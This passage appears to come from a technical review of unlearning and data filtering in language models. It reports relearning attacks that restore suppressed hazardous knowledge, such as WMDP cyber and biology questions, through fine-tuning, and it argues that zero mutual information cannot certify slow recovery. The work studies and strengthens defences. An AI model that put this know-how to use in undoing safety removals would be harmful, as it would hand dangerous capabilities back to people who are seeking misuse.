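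The birthdays also allowed a check on whether T and V were independent. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% on V after training on T, so it learned little or nothing about V from T. The same check on the other datasets would need a model pretrained without their facts.

In another check, Deeb and Roger deliberately hid the birthdays. They taught the birthdays to the first half of the network's layers, froze those layers, and trained only the second half to unlearn some of them. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on others stayed at 82%. Retraining on T raised accuracy on the unlearned birthdays to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden facts even when only some of the birthdays are hidden. After a wider search over training settings, the test also recovered accuracy from a model defended with Representation Noising.

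Failing to recover V is less conclusive. Deeb and Roger note that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so retraining on T might not reveal V. The design also does not suit broad abilities such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent pieces.

### Methods that resist retraining on independent facts

The 88% figure is for methods from 2024, and some newer ones do much better. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. The table shows percentage accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions before and after retraining, with MMLU as a measure of general knowledge.

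| Method | MMLU | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.1 | 57.6 | – |
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 60.4 | 26.0 | 52.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

MLP Breaking trains the outputs of certain layers to be perpendicular to their original values on the forget set. Xiao and colleagues found that ordinary unlearning mostly moves activations along the few directions in which they vary most, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of that movement. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes these dominant directions before computing the loss. CIR, an earlier method, removes dominant directions from the gradient instead.

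Fine-tuning restored 91% of the original accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing when RMU was used, and 20% with the best combination. Most of the improvement came from CIR. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking lowered the final score by 3.8 points, while adding CIR lowered it by 18.6.

According to the theory behind MCU, relearning reverses a fraction of about 1 − exp(−cσ²t) of the change along a direction, where σ² is the variance of the activations in that direction, t is the number of training steps and c is a constant. Recovery therefore takes a hundred times as long in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. This explains slow recovery but does not imply that the knowledge is gone. Xiao and colleagues add that relearning gradients along low-variance directions tend to cancel out, so even unlimited training might not reliably reverse the changes there.

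### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) call forgetting reversible if brief fine-tuning restores nearly all the original accuracy on the forget set, and catastrophic if unlearning also badly reduces accuracy on the retain set. A developer wants forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

The main experiments tested unlearning of research abstracts and computer code in Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning easily reversed a single round of unlearning. For instance, one version of gradient ascent cut accuracy on the data to be forgotten from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, and fine-tuning on that data brought it back to about 77%.

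Xu and colleagues then made 100 unlearning requests in a row, using plain gradient ascent at three learning rates. Each cell gives the value after unlearning, then after relearning.

| Learning rate for unlearning | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Mean PCA distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16.8 / 80.8 | 14.4 / 65.2 | 9.6 / 2.1 |
| Middle | 9.1 / 80.0 | 6.2 / 65.0 | 11.5 / 1.4 |
| Highest | 0.0 / 2.1 | 0.0 / 1.8 | 133.2 / 104.6 |

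The high forget accuracy after relearning could reflect recovered knowledge or new learning, because Xu and colleagues had just trained the model on the forget set. In two rows it exceeds the original 78.9%, so some of it must be new learning. The retain accuracy is better evidence because the relearning data did not include the retain set. This accuracy returned almost to its original 65.5%, which suggests that unlearning had suppressed that knowledge without destroying it.

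To compute the mean PCA distance, Xu and colleagues take the two directions in which each layer's original activations vary most, measure how far the activations have moved within that plane, and average over the layers. They also track the angle of the main direction, CKA, and Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the loss is to each weight. After a single round of unlearning, all four barely changed.

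After 100 requests, accuracy was low at every learning rate, but the PCA distance was more than ten times larger in the one case where relearning failed, so it helped predict recovery. In that case, however, the distance on the retain set was almost as large, at 121. The large distances were therefore a sign of general damage to the network and do not show that the forgotten material in particular was removed.

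Xu and colleagues found one candidate for irreversible forgetting without catastrophic damage. They combined gradient ascent and retain-set training with WAGLE, which updates only the most influential weights. Forget accuracy fell to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9% after training on half of the retain set. In a second setting, it fell to 27.8% and recovered to 31.5% after training on unrelated data. They call the forgetting only "seemingly irreversible" because they restricted the relearning data. In their main experiments, as little as 10% of the forget set was enough to restore performance. Unlearning also lowered retain accuracy by 10 to 14 points, a large drop for a method meant to be targeted.

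### How probe and recovery results compare

*Suppression is not Deletion*, a 2026 study of programming models, used four unlearning methods to make models with about 7 billion parameters stop suggesting outdated library functions. At every stage of unlearning, linear probes distinguished outdated from current usage as well as they did on the original model. A small amount of fine-tuning of the same models then brought the outdated suggestions back, in two model families and for two libraries. The fine-tuning result is stronger evidence than the probe result, because it shows that the models could readily produce outdated usage again. A probe only has to tell old usage from new, which is easier and may be possible from the wording of the code.

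Measurements of the activations can also partly predict recovery. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) scores how accessible the forgotten knowledge is inside a model before relearning. Models with higher scores recovered more (a rank correlation of 0.35) and needed fewer training steps to recover (−0.70). The score was not enough to establish that any particular fact was gone.

The tests answer different questions, and each needs its own control.

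| Test | What stays fixed | If the knowledge appears | If it does not appear | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | All the network's weights | The activations contain usable information | This probe could not extract any | The same probe on a retrained reference |
| Fine-tuning on the forget set | Only the architecture and the starting weights | The model recovered it or learned it afresh | The model resists this amount of training, or is broken | The same training on a model that never saw the data |
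| Fine-tuning on independent facts | The tested facts stay out of training | The weights still held those facts | The facts are gone, or the model hides each one separately | A model without the facts, to check that they are independent |
| Fine-tuning on unrelated text | Everything about the topic stays out of training | The weights still held the knowledge | Very little, since the training may not affect how the model hides it | Scores on other topics, to detect general repair |

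Feng and colleagues found that relearning tended to need fewer examples when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the unlearning data. An auditor who tries only one format may therefore attribute slow relearning to successful removal when the cause is a mismatch in format.

### Models that never saw the data

Most pretrained models have no counterpart trained without the forget set. O'Brien and colleagues created such counterparts for knowledge related to biological weapons by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with all the data and some with filtered data. The strong filter discarded every document containing at least two terms from a list drawn from WMDP's biology texts, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A weaker version used a classifier in the final phase to keep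 documents that were probably harmless, and removed 5.0% of the documents in that phase.

Filtering did not noticeably reduce other abilities. The filtered models scored at chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the other options. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, the full length of the test and more than ten times as long as the best earlier defences.

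O'Brien and colleagues applied a defence called circuit breaking to the unfiltered model after training. Like RMU, it changes the activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores at all. The articles therefore did not supply the knowledge that returned after circuit breaking, which must have been in the weights all along.

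The filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages. O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work less well against tendencies such as toxicity, which do not depend on precise facts. They concede that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning is not much for a determined attacker, though good training data may be harder to obtain than computing power.

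The evaluation was also limited to one model size, one subject and questions with fixed answer options. Training on deliberately false biology texts often raised the filtered models' scores, so a higher score does not always mean that a model has learned correct facts. A difference in speed can also be misleading, because in 2026 Rosati and colleagues nearly closed the gap between filtered and unfiltered models by rescaling weights without changing the outputs.

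## Why zero information does not guarantee slow recovery

Fine-tuning tests cover only the attacks that someone tried. Developers often report that their defences withstand thousands of fine-tuning examples, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the best defence withstood only several hundred steps in outside testing. A mathematical guarantee would not depend on which attacks the testers thought of. If removing information makes an ability hard to relearn, a developer could measure the information that remains and calculate the minimum number of training steps an attacker would need. In October 2026, Rosati and colleagues proved that a calculation using only mutual information cannot give a useful minimum in general.

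### Recovery time and certificates

Suppose an attacker fine-tunes the released weights θ₀ on a harmful dataset, and let L(θ_t) be the loss on that dataset after t updates. The recovery time is the number of updates the loss takes to reach a chosen threshold ε:

τ(θ₀) = the smallest t for which L(θ_t) ≤ ε

The recovery time τ depends on the optimiser, the step size and the choice of weights to train. If the loss never reaches the threshold, τ is infinite. Rosati and colleagues assume that the released model starts above the threshold, so recovery takes at least one update.

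A certificate is a lower bound on recovery time that a developer computes from some statistic γ of the released model, such as I(Z;Y):

B(γ(θ₀)) ≤ τ(θ₀)

The inequality must hold for every model in a stated class and every attack in a stated family. A bound of one update adds nothing to the starting assumption, which already implies it.

For language models, the injectivity result described earlier already rules out a useful certificate based on exact mutual information. At almost all weights, I(Z;Y) equals I(X;Y), which depends only on the data. The certificate would therefore guarantee the same minimum number of updates for a network with random weights as for a model one update away from the threshold, so that minimum could not exceed one. The 2026 proof covers the exceptional weights at which I(Z;Y) is exactly zero, which this argument leaves out.

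### Recovery in one step

Let the input X be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y = X. The network has a single weight a and outputs Z = aX. The developer releases it with a = 0, so Z is 0 for every input and I(Z;Y) = 0. The attacker then trains on the squared error. Because X² = 1, the loss is the same for every example:

L(a) = ½(aX − X)² = ½(a − 1)²

The gradient of the loss is a − 1, which is −1 at release. One gradient step of size 1, computed from a single labelled example, moves a from 0 to 1. The output then equals Y for every input, the loss drops from 0.5 to zero, and I(Z;Y) rises from zero to 1 bit.

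Smaller steps slow recovery. With steps of size 0.1, the loss takes 19 updates to fall below 0.01. But a certificate has to hold for every attack in the family, so if the family includes steps of size 1, the bound at zero information cannot exceed one update.

The weights in this example can also contain no information about the harmful data. Suppose the developer filters out the harmful dataset D and trains a separate weight on independent harmless data, leaving a at 0. The released weights are then independent of D, so I(D;θ₀) = 0, but the attack still succeeds in one step without affecting the harmless task. I(D;θ₀) is also a weak measure of ability because it concerns only one sample. A model trained on a different sample from the same harmful source would also have I(D;θ₀) = 0, even though it might already have the ability.

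This network is learning the task for the first time rather than recovering it, but a developer worried about misuse cares how soon the model acquires the ability either way. The input still determines the answer, and the network only has to learn which sign to use.

The same can be true of larger networks. Rosati and colleagues return to the linear layer Z = Wφ(X) + b, whose output carries no information when W = 0. The derivative of Z with respect to W depends on the features φ(X) but not on W, so it is the same as before removal. If φ comes from a capable pretrained model, the layer still has good features to learn from.

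### The same function at different speeds

Different sets of weights can compute the same function. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this fact to criticise theories that explain a network's performance on new data by the curvature of its loss. For ReLU networks, they constructed networks that compute the same function but have arbitrarily greater loss curvature.

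Rosati and colleagues apply the same idea to information. Models that compute the same function have the same mutual information between their outputs and any other variable, but their gradients can differ, and so can their recovery times. A guarantee based on information therefore gives all of them the same lower bound on recovery time, which cannot exceed the recovery time of the fastest. Probes have the same limit if the equivalent models also share the activations being probed, because the models then get identical scores, which cannot be used to predict which will recover sooner.

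In one demonstration, six equivalent versions of Pythia-14M, a very small language model, took between 865 and 1,825 steps to learn the same 128 random associations. Because the associations were random, none of the versions could have contained information about them beforehand.

A certificate could still be useful despite this limit if even the fastest equivalent model recovered slowly. The one-step example rules this out, and adding a second weight shows how widely recovery times can vary. Let Z = abX, so the loss is ½(ab − 1)². Any release with a = 0 outputs zero and carries no information about Y. The table shows the results for steps of size 1 and a threshold of 0.01.

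| Release (a, b) | Gradient at release | Product ab after one step | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 step |
| (0, 0.1) | (−0.1, 0) | 0.01 | 5 steps |
| (0, 0.01) | (−0.01, 0) | 0.0001 | 8 steps |
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | Never |

Rosati and colleagues compare (0, 1) with (0, 0). Both minimise the removal loss ½E[Z²], so the outcome of the attack depends on which one the removal training reaches. The protection at (0, 0) is fragile, though, because moving b slightly away from zero leaves the output unchanged but allows the attacker's training to start.

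*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds essentially the same example from a small ReLU network. It also proves that, to a first approximation, the gain in a forbidden ability from a single update is at most proportional to the size of the attacker's gradient along the directions that affect that ability. Small gradients at release therefore limit the first step, but not the whole recovery in the same way. With b = 0.1, the first step achieves a hundredth as much as with b = 1, yet recovery takes only five steps instead of one, because training enlarges b as well as a.

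Li and colleagues tested the same point on a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model that had never learned about certain invented authors from TOFU. They used some facts about these authors to suppress the topic, then fine-tuned the model on other facts about them. Fine-tuning raised a score for how much of the answers the model could reproduce from 0.112 to 0.326 after suppression with NPO, and from 0.032 to 0.257 after suppression with RMU. The final scores were lower than they would have been without suppression, but the model still learned.

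### The tangent kernel

The tangent kernel describes how a gradient step changes a model's outputs. Let z be the list of the model's outputs on the attack data, g the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs, and J the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A step of size η changes the weights by −ηJᵀg, which changes the outputs by approximately −ηJJᵀg. The matrix

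K = JJᵀ

is the tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced. Each entry measures how much training on one example moves the output on another. The loss falls by approximately η gᵀKg per step, so speed depends both on the size of K and on how well it aligns with the change that the task requires.

In the one-step example, the inputs +1 and −1 give a kernel with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). To learn Y = X, the network must change its two outputs by (1, −1), a vector that the kernel doubles. If the task were instead to output 1 for both inputs, the required change would be (1, 1), which the kernel maps to zero, so the same released network could not learn the task at all. In the two-weight example, the kernel is a² + b² times the one above, so it is zero when a = b = 0.

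Rosati and colleagues turn this into a bound. Let L* be the lowest attainable loss, and suppose that at every step of the attack

gᵀKg ≥ λ‖g‖² and ½‖g‖² ≥ c(L(θ_t) − L*)

for some positive constants λ and c. If the loss is smooth and the steps are small enough, then

L(θ_t) − L* ≤ (1 − ηcλ)^t (L(θ₀) − L*)

With η = 0.1 and c = 1, the excess loss falls to a hundredth of its starting value within 44 steps if λ = 1, and within 459 if λ = 0.1. These are upper limits on recovery time, so they guarantee fast recovery when the kernel is large in the right direction. Recovery could still be fast when it isn't, so certifying slow recovery requires a lower limit.

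An experiment with Pythia-160M isolated the effect of the kernel's size. Rosati and colleagues froze the language model and attached a classifier for four news topics. They released the classifier with one layer set to zero, so its representation was the same for every article and I(Z;Y) was exactly zero. They then trained that layer in versions with identical outputs but different kernel sizes. The table gives results from five runs per version, all with the same step size.

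| Kernel size, relative to the largest | Median steps to 70% accuracy | Test accuracy after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 85.3% |
| 0.0625 | 6 | 84.3% |
| 0.0039 | 31 | 80.1% |
| 0.0004 | 306 | 83.1% |
| 0.0001 | Not within 500 | 31.4% |
| 0 | Not within 500 | 26.5% |

All of these versions carried zero information, yet recovery took from one step to more than 500. The slow versions had no real protection unless the kernel was exactly zero, because a suitably larger step size would eliminate the delay.

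The kernel can also help in designing unlearning methods. Xiao and colleagues use it in their theory of why relearning reverses some changes to a language model sooner than others. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026) applies it to knowledge-graph embeddings, which store a vector for each entity and each relation and use them to score possible facts. Ordinary training on other facts brought deleted ones back, and did so more than the same training did in a retrained reference model. This happened because the deleted and new facts shared entity vectors.

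Fazel and colleagues' method uses the kernel to predict how later training will move each deleted fact's score, then optimises the score after that predicted change. It cut the excess recovery left by the strongest earlier knowledge-graph method by 46–63% on one dataset and 50–82% on another. The prediction is tractable because each score depends on only three vectors. The method assumes that later training does not adapt to the released model, an assumption that fits ordinary use better than a deliberate attack.

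### Training order

Recovery time can change even when the information in the weights stays the same. Rosati and colleagues show this with a model that outputs its only weight, θ, for every input. The weight starts at 0, and the model trains on one example at a time with step size η. One harmful example has a label Y, equally likely to be +1 or −1, and all the harmless examples have the label 0.

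Harmless examples that come before the harmful one leave θ at 0. The harmful example moves it to ηY, and each harmless example after that multiplies it by 1 − η. After k of them,

θ = η(1 − η)^k Y

The sign of θ always determines Y, so the weight contains 1 bit of information about the harmful example wherever that example comes in training. The loss on it is ½(1 − η(1 − η)^k)², which grows with k, the number of harmless examples that follow. If η = 0.5, the loss is 0.125 when the harmful example comes last and almost 0.5 when 49 harmless ones follow it. Fine-tuning with steps of size 0.1 then brings the loss below 0.01 in 12 updates in the first case and 19 in the second. A model that had never seen the harmful example would also need 19, so in the second case the 1 bit of information doesn't speed up the attacker's fine-tuning.

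Rosati and colleagues also varied when Pythia-160M trained on a target task within a stream of general text, then measured how quickly the model recovered the task. Recovery tended to be faster when the target task came later. On news classification, recovery time dropped sharply when the task came near the end of the stream, but the effect was smaller on a text-generation task. They did not measure the information in the weights, so only the one-weight example shows that recovery time can change while the information stays fixed.

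### Experiments on scrubbed and filtered models

Rosati and colleagues trained BERT-Tiny, a small language model with two transformer layers, to sort news articles into four topics. They then removed its ability to recognise two of them, world news and business, by pushing its activations on those articles towards its activations on the other two topics, while continuing to train it on those other two. In the table, usable information means the information a logistic-regression probe could extract from the last layer.

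| Model | Accuracy on scrubbed topics | Usable information (nats) | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before scrubbing | 91.7% | 0.457 | 0 |
| Scrubbed, three seeds | 53.4% | 0.115 | 252 |
| Pretrained, not trained on the news topics | About 50% | – | 75 |
| Random weights | 50.0% | 0.140 | More than 1,000 |

For one seed, Rosati and colleagues compared the scrubbed model with a second version that had the same outputs and hidden activations. The original scrubbed model needed 280 steps to recover, and the second version needed 25. Both had the same information in their activations, so information cannot explain the difference. The sum of the kernel's diagonal entries was roughly twice as large in the second version, but recovery was 11 times faster, so the kernel's overall size does not fully explain the difference either.

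The factor of 11 comes from a single seed and may not be typical. The comparison uses the best of three step sizes for each version, but both did best with the largest, so an even larger one might have changed the gap.

The other rows also suggest that information is a poor predictor of recovery. The random network had slightly more usable information than the scrubbed model but was by far the slowest to learn. The pretrained model that had skipped the news training learned the topics faster than the scrubbed model relearned them, which suggests that scrubbing added some resistance. However, the two models also differed greatly in accuracy on the other topics (34% and 96%), so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scrubbing.

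The largest experiment used two 6.9-billion-parameter models from O'Brien and colleagues, one trained on all the data and the other on filtered data. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned both on WMDP's biology questions for 293 updates, with three seeds. They also tested an equivalent version of each model, chosen to make the filtered model learn faster and the unfiltered one more slowly.

| Model | Median updates to 60% training accuracy | Final training accuracy | Final accuracy on new questions |
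|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, original | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered, original | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, faster equivalent | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, slower equivalent | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

As released, the filtered model learned more slowly than the unfiltered one. The faster equivalent of the filtered model no longer lagged on the training questions, and the gap on new questions narrowed from 14.7 points to 6.0. The slower equivalent of the unfiltered model took longer to learn than the original filtered model, even though no data had been removed from its training. A difference in recovery time between two released models is therefore weak evidence of how much information filtering removed.

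The experiment does not establish Rosati and colleagues' further claim that the original resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the particular choice of equivalent weights. By their own argument, a fair comparison would use the fastest version of both the filtered and unfiltered models, but they report no faster version of the unfiltered model. The 100 new questions are also too few to tell whether the remaining 6-point gap is real. The original study fine-tuned on long texts for up to 10,000 steps, which is a very different test from this experiment's 293 updates on multiple-choice questions.

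### The conflict with the 2024 theorem

Theorem 1 in Rosati et al. (2024) implies that an attack is least likely to succeed where I(X;Z) is lowest. The release (0, 1) is a counterexample, because I(X;Z) is zero there but the attack succeeds in one step.

Large gradients also have opposite effects in the two papers. In the 2024 proof, large gradients along the way make a successful attack less likely. In the 2026 bound, gᵀKg is the squared length of the loss gradient with respect to the weights, so a larger gradient means a larger drop in the loss per step. The gradient has length 1 at (0, 1) and length 0 at (0, 0). By the 2024 reasoning, (0, 1) should be the harder starting point, but the network recovers immediately from there and never moves from (0, 0).

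Large gradients can slow training if the attacker's steps are too big for the curvature of the loss. From (0, 10), a step of size 1 overshoots and raises the loss from 0.5 to about 4,900, but a single step of size 0.01 reaches zero loss. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proves that defences which rely on slowing convergence have limited security against attackers with enough knowledge and computing power.

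Nguyen and colleagues' lower bounds for BECON are consistent with the 2026 paper's claim that small gradients favour the defender. These bounds are closer to a certificate than the tangent-kernel bound is, but they depend on the gradients at every step of the attack, which a developer cannot determine from the released model. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it, and they claim no universal guarantee.

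### What a guarantee would need

Rosati and colleagues limit their conclusion to guarantees based on mutual information alone, and do not argue that unlearning or filtering is useless. Either method can raise the starting loss, change which representations training can reach, or alter the gradients in ways that slow an attack. But zero information does not ensure any of these effects, so a developer has to establish them separately.

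A guarantee of slow recovery would have to limit how much progress an attacker can make at every step of every permitted attack. Measuring the tangent kernel at release is not enough, because the kernel changes as the network learns. If an attacker can easily switch to an equivalent set of weights, the limit must also hold for whichever reachable set allows the fastest recovery.

Some attacks, such as natural gradient descent, do not depend on the choice of equivalent weights. Natural gradient descent measures each step by how much it changes the model's predictions. Rosati and colleagues leave open what could guarantee resistance to such attacks, but zero information would not guarantee it. In the one-step example, if the squared error is treated as Gaussian noise with variance 1, the natural gradient equals the ordinary gradient and recovery still takes one step.

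These results apply only when someone can train the model. While the weights stay fixed, I(Z;Y) = 0 still guarantees that no head or probe can extract anything about Y from Z.
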